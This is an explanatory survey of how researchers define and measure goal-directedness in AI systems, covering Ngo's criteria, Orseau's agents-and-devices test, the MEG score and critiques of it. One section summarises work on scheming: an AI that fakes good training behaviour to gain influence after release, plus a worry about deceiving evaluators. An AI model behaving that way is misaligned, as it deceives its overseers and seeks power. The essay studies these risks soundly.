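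Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, explains part of the appeal of a structural definition. No procedure can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do, so a purely behavioural definition can't provide a check that always works. The theorem doesn't rule out checking for a particular mechanism, such as a loop that scores options and keeps the best. But the mechanism can still be hard to find, because a programmer can write the same search in many ways and a trained neural network consists of numbers with no loop labelled among them.

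Ngo's six criteria suggest what to look for:

| Ability | What the system does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only one type of plan |
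| Consequentialism | Chooses the plan whose outcome it values most | A person who keeps a promise whatever the results |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, immediate events |
| Coherence | Is united in carrying out the plan it judges best | A person torn between conflicting desires |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans when circumstances change | A member of a group of AIs that can carry out the group's plan but not rethink it |

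All six come in degrees. Ngo thought that a calculator probably has none of them, and that a satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams. He called the list a starting point, but preferred it to Hubinger and colleagues' definition. That definition does not distinguish a planner from a method that merely steps downhill, and it requires an explicitly represented objective, which even a human brain may not contain.

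Shimi objected that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together just describe an optimiser, which still needs an objective to judge outcomes by. Ngo answered that his version relies more on the system representing the values of its choices, but he didn't know how much this improved things.

### Inferring the mechanism from behaviour

We could avoid some of the difficulty of looking inside a system if its behaviour were a reliable guide to its mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* examines this possibility using *automata*, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between states. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol fix the next state. A nondeterministic one may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string of symbols if any possible route ends in an accepting state.

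Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent may be much larger. A nondeterministic automaton can accept strings of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is 1 with 11 states, but a deterministic one needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An observer who sees only which strings the machine accepts will find the 11-state description simpler. If inspection of the machine reveals 1,024 states and no nondeterminism, then it is nondeterministic "behaviourally" but not "mechanistically".

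A system is behaviourally goal-directed if the best way to predict what it does is to suppose that it has a goal. It is mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide its insides into a goal and a process that pursues it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that a system with either property will also have the other when its goal is complicated enough and its environments are varied enough. If so, a system that tends to achieve its goal would contain explicit optimisation, and one that does so reliably would have an optimising mechanism that works in many environments. A system that seems to have a simple goal would contain an explicit representation of that goal.

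Nobody has established these conjectures, and the main doubt is how much past optimisation a collection of rules of thumb can store. A maze-solver, for example, might use good rules of thumb or a *depth-first search*, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. Shimi argued that the two would behave differently in some maze, and that they seem the same only because they agree on the mazes used for training and testing.

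*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, a question from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant's fuller conjecture is that the structure must be in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to our attention. The noughts-and-crosses table is not a counterexample, because minimax produced it. But allowing the structure to lie outside the program makes the conjecture less useful for prediction, since the table still can't adapt to new rules.

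### Clean and messy goals

Even if we could see everything inside a system, we might not find a separate part that is its goal. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. In the *clean* kind, the system has something like a slot for a goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If an engineer changes such a delivery robot's destination from "flats" to "hospital", the same map-reading and planning will take it to the new address. In the *messy* kind, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and skills.

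Messy systems tend to be more brittle. Carlsmith calls a system "sphex-ish" if a slight change in its inputs would stop its rules of thumb from serving its apparent goal. He puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never done, but they also take a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar. Rules of thumb also have advantages. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market.

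Whether a system is clean or messy affects what happens if its goal changes. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals. Bob can't simply apply all his abilities to the new task, because they are mixed up with his values. A messy AI might likewise do worse at tasks it performs only as a means to something else. But Carlsmith doesn't find messiness reassuring, since humans are messy and still seek power.

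Carlsmith also describes a sceptic who says that an AI model is just a policy that scores well in training, and who refuses to predict anything about its behaviour outside training. Carlsmith does not claim to refute this view, but he points out that arguments about AI seeking power depend on the further assumptions that the AI's behaviour in new situations will point in a consistent direction and that it will reason about means to its ends. He thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways in which thinking about AI risk could be badly mistaken.

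### The same training record with different motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025, is similarly cautious about mechanisms but still makes predictions. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many patterns of computation. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that predicts which actions will lead to some result and favours them. This only models the AI's inputs and outputs, and doesn't imply that any part of the network is a belief or a desire. The result can also be a feature of the action itself, such as a closing bracket after each opening one, so the model can describe both goal-directed and rule-like behaviour, even within one AI.

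Suppose developers reward a coding agent for the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from another AI model. An agent that wants the reward itself will do very well. So will a *schemer*, which might want to maximise paperclips in the long run, and gets good scores so that developers will release it and give it influence. An agent with a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the other model, can do equally well if those motives have the right weights. All three can behave identically during training, but after release the schemer will try to gain power, while the agent with mixed motives may carry on much as before.

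The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises this difference between training and release. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which may matter most, and adds that AIs may come to influence one another through something like culture.

The example shows that "behaviour" is ambiguous. Shimi meant everything a system would do in every situation, which is enough to distinguish the three agents, but a training record covers only some situations and doesn't distinguish them. Shimi's principle therefore still holds, but anyone who has only the record needs further evidence, from the network's workings or from a new test. For instance, developers could credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept, whereas one that wants influence after release would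 try to hide its aims.

A reader of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* worried that a goal-directed system could imitate any behaviour for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal, but he was not sure that we could detect the deception. His reply answers the worry if we consider the system's complete behaviour, but it is little help to someone who has to decide today whether to release the system, which is why Filan wanted a check beforehand.

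### What depends on the observer

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah noticed that things seem less intelligent once we understand them. Somebody who can instantly say which day of the week a date fell on seems brilliant until he explains how he does it. Similarly, we may say that something has goals because we don't understand how it works.

Shah therefore distinguished between a goal that predicts a system accurately and one that is only our best guess. If the argument about AI risk rested on such a guess, it would be that we don't know what an intelligent AI would do, so we should assume it pursues a goal and will therefore gather power. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse this, but he suspected that people might rely on it without noticing, because by default they model anything that does interesting things as having a goal.

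We can test whether a goal is only a best guess by learning how the system works and seeing whether the goal is still useful. A commenter on Filan's essay expected goals to disappear under this test, and gave the example of bubbles in boiling water, which form, move towards lower pressure, grow, split, merge and vanish, rather like bacteria. The commenter thought we see no agency in bubbles because we know how they work and can make more at will. Filan disagreed, saying that he could fully understand and reproduce a program that runs UCB, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. The minimax program is evidence for his view, because even someone who has read every line of it can predict its move most easily by asking which move wins.

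ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, no longer appears to have a goal once we know how it worked. It picked out keywords and rephrased what people typed as questions. Users quickly became attached to it, although a few simple rules explained everything it did. A strong impression of a mind is therefore poor evidence by itself that there is one.

New information can also change the verdict more than once, even though the system itself stays the same. *Goal-directedness*, a researcher's notes at the start of a project on the subject, mentions an agent that collects only some of a set of apparently identical objects. Suppose a robot picks up 10 of 20 grey balls. There are 184,756 ways to do this, so specifying its choice takes about 17.5 bits, and no simple goal seems to explain it. Then we discover that those ten balls are steel. "It collects steel balls" now explains the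 choice and predicts what the robot will do with the next twenty. But if we then find a magnet in its gripper, "steel sticks to it" predicts just as much. The researcher hoped to find a definition under which such discoveries usually make little difference.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* similarly applies Bennett's unity condition to a chameleon catching a fly. If one fairly simple mechanism turns out to make the chameleon's tongue shoot out whenever a fly is near, we should stop saying that it wants to eat the fly. Hubinger and colleagues look inside a system for a mechanism that confirms it is an optimiser, whereas under Bennett's condition we look for one that explains the behaviour without referring to a goal.

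The observer's knowledge affects which description is best, but the observer can't choose how well a description predicts. Someone who says the robot wants steel balls should expect it to try another method when the magnet fails, and anyone can check whether it does. However, Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such observations amount to an objective measurement of goal-directedness.

### Five tests for a definition

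In a literature review, Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman collected five tests that a definition of goal-directedness might have to pass. The tests reflect other writers' intuitions, and the three did not endorse them all.

- *Restricted goals:* the definition doesn't let every utility function count as a goal.
- *Explanation:* the more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal explains its behaviour, compared with a mechanical description.
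- *Generalisation:* a more goal-directed system adapts better to changes in its environment.
- *Far-sightedness:* a more goal-directed system considers consequences further in the future.
- *Efficiency:* a more goal-directed system moves towards its goal faster. It needs only a minimal ability to succeed.

Far-sightedness is the most doubtful criterion, since hardly anyone outside AI safety requires it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves it out of the structural version because changing a single number, the discount factor, can make a short-sighted agent far-sighted. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 per step values a reward ten steps away at about 0.1% of an immediate one, while an agent with a factor of 0.99 values it at about 90%. The second agent may be more dangerous, but it doesn't seem any more goal-directed than the first.

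The *quantilizer* may also be a counterexample to the efficiency test. This proposed design picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best. It is meant to achieve a goal without the side effects of pursuing it to extremes. It is deliberately less efficient, but may still achieve its goal in many settings.

The table gives the review's verdicts on three proposals.

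| Test | Intentional stance | Ngo's six criteria | Kosoy's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Weak, as it does not say what a goal is | Promising but hard to assess, as goals consist of the system's concepts | A goal is a utility function with a prior |
| Explanation | Strong, by definition | Good, from both goals and mechanism | Clear for a perfect score, uncertain for lower ones |
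| Generalisation | Good | Good, if the system is competent | Good, for a fixed goal |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Required, under "scale" | Not addressed |
| Efficiency | Good | Should follow from planning and flexibility | Good, for a fixed goal |

Kosoy gave a short proof for the last entry. Suppose two policies have the same goal, which takes 400 bits to describe together with its prior, and their highest scores for it are 100 and 60. Every policy that does at least as well as the first then takes at least 500 bits to describe. Because the second scores only 60, some policy under 500 bits does at least as well as the second. That policy must do worse than the first, so the second does too.

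Each proposal also has a weakness that the tests don't capture. Dennett's stance applies when a goal explains a system better, but he doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against ease of calculation, or how many errors to allow. Ngo's list is more useful for understanding how goal-directedness might arise than for predicting what a goal-directed system will do. Kosoy's definition is exact but so compressed that its consequences are hard to see. The reviewers thought it was one of the two most promising proposals. The other was a version of the intentional stance that uses utility functions.

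### Which definition to look for

Some researchers doubted that a definition needs to fit common intuitions. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the review, wanted a definition that would make the standard arguments about AI risk work. He said that if there isn't one, those arguments are wrong. Shah also preferred the definition that best supports the risk argument, and he doubted that a definition based on how people explain behaviour would reveal much about risk.

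These methods can classify the same system differently. Most people would say the robot that does whatever its owner wants has a goal. But it may have no reason to resist being switched off, so someone looking for the property behind the risk argument might exclude it. The minimax program is easy to classify by intuition, but its plans end with the game, so the risk argument doesn't apply to it.

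Shimi had tried working backwards from the risk arguments to a definition of goal-directedness and given up. The arguments that a goal-directed AI would improve itself, or become more rational, all assume that it will do whatever makes it better at achieving its goal. Since that is roughly what a definition should explain, the arguments were little help to him. He preferred to make the common ideas precise first and then see whether the arguments hold. Kokotajlo replied that trying hard to find a property that makes the arguments work, and failing, would be better evidence against them.

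His method carries its own risk of building the conclusion into the definition. If "goal-directed" simply meant "tends to gather power", it would be trivial that goal-directed AI gathers power, and the whole argument would depend on showing that people will build such AI.

The two sides later moved closer to agreement. Kokotajlo accepted that intuitions could guide the search for a definition, as long as the definition didn't have to satisfy them, and Shimi agreed. Ngo doubted that the methods were distinct, because anyone who starts from intuitions has to choose between those about ordinary people and those about superintelligent machines. He didn't expect a formal definition of agency any more than one of tables or democracy. Instead, he proposed looking for the traits that make an AI much more dangerous but only slightly more capable, and designing training that prevents some of them.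 Shimi thought that researchers didn't yet understand those traits well enough to design such training.

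## Scoring how well a goal explains the choices

Dennett's intentional stance applies when a goal explains a system's behaviour better than other descriptions do, but he gave no way of calculating how much better. Several researchers have tried to calculate this by comparing how probable the system's choices are if it pursues a certain goal with how probable they are under a rival hypothesis that leaves the goal out.

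Suppose the delivery robot passes ten junctions, each with two exits, and takes the exit nearer the flats at nine of them. If it is heading for the flats and takes the nearer exit with probability 0.9 at each junction, the probability of this exact series of turns is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it tosses a coin at each junction, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The turns are therefore about 40 times as probable if the robot is heading for the flats as they are if it is tossing a coin.

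But the result depends on which rival the goal is compared with, and a coin is easy to beat. If the robot turned left every time, the rule "always turn left" predicts all ten turns with certainty and does better than the goal.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goal-based explanations with an alternative that is hard to beat. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by listing how it responds to each input, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and work out its actions from that. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. They consider a thermostat borderline, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

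Before seeing any behaviour, an observer gives each class a probability of one half and divides it among the members of that class. After seeing the behaviour, the observer calculates how probable it is under each member and applies Bayes' rule.

The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. These inputs have 24 combinations, and the triangle could make any of four moves in response to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Treated as an agent, it could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. Both classes allowed for mistakes.

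Suppose, for example, that the triangle moves right ten times along a corridor to a balloon, and each step is the only best move towards it. Averaged over every degree of reliability, an agent with this goal makes all ten best moves with probability 1/11. Dividing the prior among four balloons reduces this to 1/44, and the other three goals add almost nothing. A device is in the same situation at every step, with a clear cell ahead after a move to the right. Averaged over all the ways it might respond, it moves right ten times in a row with probability 1/286, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent.

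Now suppose the triangle moves right five times, turns off through a side opening although the corridor ahead is clear, and takes five steps up to a balloon. The agent's figure is still 1/44, because a goal explains the turn. The device's falls to 1/17,640, because a reflex doesn't explain why the same situation led to two different moves. The odds in favour of the agent rise to about 400 to 1.

The table gives some of the published results as negative log-probabilities. Lower figures are better, and each point lower means the hypothesis made the path about 2.7 times as probable.

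| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours describing the triangle as an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because reaching that balloon at all takes a long series of fairly good moves. Like the weak chess player, the triangle can pursue a goal badly and still be easiest to describe in terms of that goal.

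Some of these verdicts depend on which possibilities the observer allowed for. For the triangle that appeared to change goals, the agent explanation scores 30.30 if the model lets agents occasionally switch goals. Without switching, it scores 92.14, and the device explanation does better. In the wall-following case, "it wants to avoid walls" could not have been chosen because the list of goals included only balloons.

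The final probabilities show only which of the two hypotheses does better, so one can have a high probability even when neither explains the path. For the random path, the triangle came out as a device with probability 0.92, but giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored 138.6, a better score than either hypothesis achieved.

The priors cause a deeper difficulty. If devices include every possible program, some devices contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, so the goal hypothesis can score better only by a limited amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which lowers the prior probability of devices that contain planners. But the agent hypothesis is not penalised for planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting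 each bit of a goal's description twice. Nothing about the system itself justifies doubling in particular, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a score for how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random choice does.

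In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of cells. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse knows which side it is on. The mouse goes to the cheese in eight trips out of ten.

The observer starts with a *causal model*, a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese. Next, the observer picks a possible decision (which way to go) and a possible target (getting the cheese), and proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

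The observer then has to work out what a mouse with this goal would do. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but a mouse may want cheese and make mistakes, so MEG considers every level of competence. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves the required average utility. (*Entropy* measures randomness, hence the name.) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. With a single choice like this one, the policy has a simple form:

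probability of going to the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

The number β stands for the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β rises it goes to the cheese more often. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the actual mouse. Here that is β = ln 2, which makes e^β equal 2 and e^−β equal ½, so the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8.

Finally, the observer compares the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under the two hypotheses:

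- Wants cheese: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- Chooses at random: log 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, β increases without limit and the predicted probability of that choice rises to 1. The log of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

The score measures evidence per trip. If the first mouse goes to the cheese in eight trips out of ten, the goal makes those ten choices about 7 times as probable as coin tosses would. If the perfect mouse goes there all ten times, the goal makes its choices 1,024 times as probable. A system that makes more choices, or has more options, can reach a higher score, so scores from short and long tasks aren't directly comparable.

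Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would improve the prediction for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse and its goal would be the same. When the observer fits β, doubling the utilities halves the best β, and the score stays at 0.69.

### Mice that avoid the cheese or ignore it

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and a very large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. Avoiding the cheese every time takes as much responsiveness to its position as finding it every time, and is just as unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The avoiding mouse would then score −0.69 for wanting cheese, while still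 scoring 0.69 for wanting to avoid it.

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, no better than chance, so the best β is 0 and the score is 0. We can predict this mouse perfectly, but assuming it wants cheese doesn't help us do so.

The score is also 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect. Suppose a keeper feeds the mouse at noon wherever it is. Every policy brings the same amount of food, so the most random policy at that level of success is random choice, and the hypothesis that the mouse wants to be fed at noon predicts its behaviour no better than random choice does. The man who dances for rain also scores 0, although he is pursuing a goal, because the causal model includes the effects of his dancing but not his beliefs about them. Alice, whose button really destroys paintings, gets a high score with a negative β, as if she wanted fewer paintings.

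If the observer doesn't know which utility function to try, they can try every function of the target and keep the best score. The target should leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, such as the twitching robot, gets the maximum score. Even with its actions left out, the robot could get the maximum score if the target includes the scuff marks on the floor.

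### Two mice in one cage

Suppose one mouse follows the smell of cheese and another follows a lamp that always hangs over the cheese. Both find the cheese every time, so both score 0.69. The score can't distinguish them because it is calculated only from their choices in this cage. For the same reason, the minimax program and the lookup table get the same score at noughts and crosses as long as the rules stay the same.

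To tell the mice apart, we have to change the cage. If we hang the lamp on a random side, the first mouse still scores 0.69 for cheese, but the lamp-follower now finds cheese half the time and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on circumstances as one of MEG's limits. They suggest scoring a system in deliberately altered environments, but leave that to later work. They also describe the opposite problem: two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores, because that move can lead them to places where they face different choices.

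MEG grew out of *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that is the ideal size for slowing the water in a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues concede that this approach handles new situations better than MEG does. But they object that somebody has to label certain variables in the diagram as "mechanisms", and that the same mouse counts as an agent with the labels and not without them.

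Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It has correctly learned that treatment A works for two in five patients and treatment B for three in five, so it prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

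Two different models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the drug raises B's success rate to four in five and lowers A's to one in five. In the other, A's success rate is four in five and B's is two in five. An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, though they have the same goal and record. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in the new situation. Roughly, this is easier when the value that the change imposes was already common in the old data.

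### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. A simulated agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. It receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and the best action otherwise. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward. With 50% it scored 0.20, and with 90% only 0.008. Using a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the choices gave higher scores, which fell in the same way, from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09. The large gap between the two scores at 10% may be due to the cliff. A few random steps there can lose so much reward that a policy that is nearly always right looks almost aimless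 when we judge it by its reward.

In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets bigger, it becomes easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to, and the score for the actual reward mostly falls. The score for the best goal found does not fall, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that covers only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the best goal found scores lower than the actual reward. This can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest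 possible score.

In these small tests, the score mostly behaves sensibly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that measuring MEG requires being able to run different policies in the environment, that the calculation may be too slow for large problems, and that a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right target.

### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a score that would be easier to compute. One way to produce a policy is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that serves it well. Another is to pick the policy itself at random. Their score for a policy is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

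Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, A and B, and in each it can either stay or move to the other. That makes four policies, each with a probability of 1/4 if we pick one at random. If we instead give each room a random reward and pick the best policy, the robot goes to the better room and stays there. "Go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" then each have a probability of 1/2, twice what they had before, so they score 2. "Never move" and "always move" are never the best policy, so they score 0. This fits intuition fairly well, although a security guard who patrols both rooms also scores 0, because rewards for being in a room can't express the goal of patrolling.

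Larger environments have too many reward functions to list, so Xu and Rivera produce many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, which attach to only a few states, as a substitute for simple goals.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states each. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often. In a taxi-driving simulation, the classifier learned to separate the policies in its training data, but tests on other policies were inconclusive. In one test, they altered trained taxi policies so that the taxi moved at about half the places where it had stood still. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies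 as more goal-directed than the originals. Random changes shouldn't make a taxi better at pursuing a goal, so the classifier may have learned to detect movement rather than goal-directedness.

They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, giving some versions feedback on every word or part-word and others feedback on just one. A classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which kind of feedback the model had received, even when it had trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace. Treating that trace as a sign of goals also assumes that sparse feedback produces goals.

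### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise both MEG and classifiers of this kind. They begin with cases where trying to get the cheese looks the same as behaving randomly.

In the first case the maze has no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering about, and MEG gives both of them 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so in a sense every mouse is as goal-directed towards the cheese as it could be. This is partly a matter of wording, since a defender of MEG can read 0 as "no evidence". But if a mouse sniffed in every corner, never checked the same corner twice, and then left, we would say that it was looking for food. MEG can't detect this because it measures only what the mouse can achieve in this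 particular maze, though adding cheese would soon distinguish the searching mouse from the wandering one.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its random behaviour is also its best behaviour. They accept that MEG may already deal with this case, and it does, because a system with one option has a maximum score of log 1 = 0. They also suggest that the 2025 measure that allows for an agent's abilities might help. But the stone's actual, random and best performance are all equal, so that formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

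In the last case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. If the goal is defined by where the mouse ends up, its choice makes no difference and the score is 0. But if the observer's model also records the route, a mouse that always falls in from the left can get the maximum score for the goal of entering from that side. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the verdict depends on how the observer describes the situation. They are right, but the two scores don't contradict each other, because they are for different goals.

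### Which cheese?

The objection about the exact content of the goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and we don't know whether cream cheese would do. It may want to eat the cheese now, save it for later or just stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis player, who may want to win or to win quickly, raises the same problem, because one goal is the other with a condition added. *The syntax and semantics of goals* has a similar example of a rat that may want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the big yellow one and a small pink one. If the rat goes to the yellow cheese first, we may have to wait for its next move to find out which pair it wants.

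MEG can score a narrower goal higher than the one the agent was built to serve. In its own CliffWorld results with four goal squares, the designers' reward covered all four and scored 18.9, while a goal covering only the nearest ones scored 35.4.

A theorem in MacDermott and colleagues' paper generalises this difficulty. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, provided the observer considers every utility function of each. Suppose the delivery robot can influence tomorrow's customer rating only through whether the parcel arrives today. It will then score at least as high for arrival as for the rating, even if its makers trained it only for ratings. An observer can therefore score the robot on arrival without waiting for the rating, but can't tell from a high score whether arrival is what the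 robot ultimately pursues.

Experiments can distinguish between any two particular goals. For example, we can offer the mouse white cheese and a yellow cube, or give the robot a customer who leaves high ratings for parcels that never arrive. But we can't test every pair of goals, because somebody can always add another condition. For most purposes that is tolerable, since an observer usually cares about only a few specific differences. Someone who wants to know whether an AI will resist being switched off doesn't need to test every other way its possible goals might differ.

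### Two mice at once

MEG treats the system as the only agent in its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore put two mice in the grid, where each can smell the cheese and takes account of what the other does. If the mice are competing and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. Game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

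An observer can still calculate a score by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, with fixed habits. This works if those habits really are fixed. If the second mouse changes its behaviour whenever the first one does, the score describes the first mouse only against the way the second was behaving at the time. This problem matters for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, and so far there is no good way to solve it within MEG.

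### Looking for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether an observer could find a goal inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used another program to predict each network's task from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Both linear and non-linear versions of this program did no better than chance.

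One argument is that different arrangements of weights can do the same job, so a goal has no unique signature inside a network. Another is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may know only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether or not she knows it.

The 1,000 networks are good evidence for a narrower conclusion than this, that we should not expect to read goals straight from raw weights. A network's weights determine everything it does. If the two tasks require different answers for some points, we could probably tell which task a network had learned by running it on those points. The information is therefore in the weights, even though the program failed to extract it. It is also doubtful that sorting points is a goal. Researchers have had more success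 with the activity inside a running network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, recovered a rough map of a maze from a language model's activity.

### Is the score about the system or the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. To test this on the smell-follower and the lamp-follower, suppose one observer chooses the cheese as the target and another chooses the lamp. While the lamp hangs over the cheese, both observers give both mice 0.69. Once the lamp hangs on a random side, the first observer gives the lamp-follower 0 and the second gives it 0.69.

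The scores differ because the observers chose different targets. But each observer can reproduce the other's score, and both will expect the lamp-follower to go to the lamp next time. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score measures how well a model fits a system, but the observer can't choose how well it fits, as with the robot and its steel balls. Their conclusion that the measure isn't objective follows only if an objective measure can't depend on any choice of target. They still accept such scores as practical tools, if users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

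*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, extends the point from goals to agency as a whole. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of them.

- *Boundary:* a person's stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action:* whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
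- *Goal:* a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation:* a policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive, but one that always gives the same response to the same input also seems fixed.

Together these choices make up a *reference frame*, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. They call the choices arbitrary, citing the result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. MEG avoids this particular problem. A system indifferent to every outcome has no reason to prefer any action, so the zero reward predicts random choice and always scores 0.

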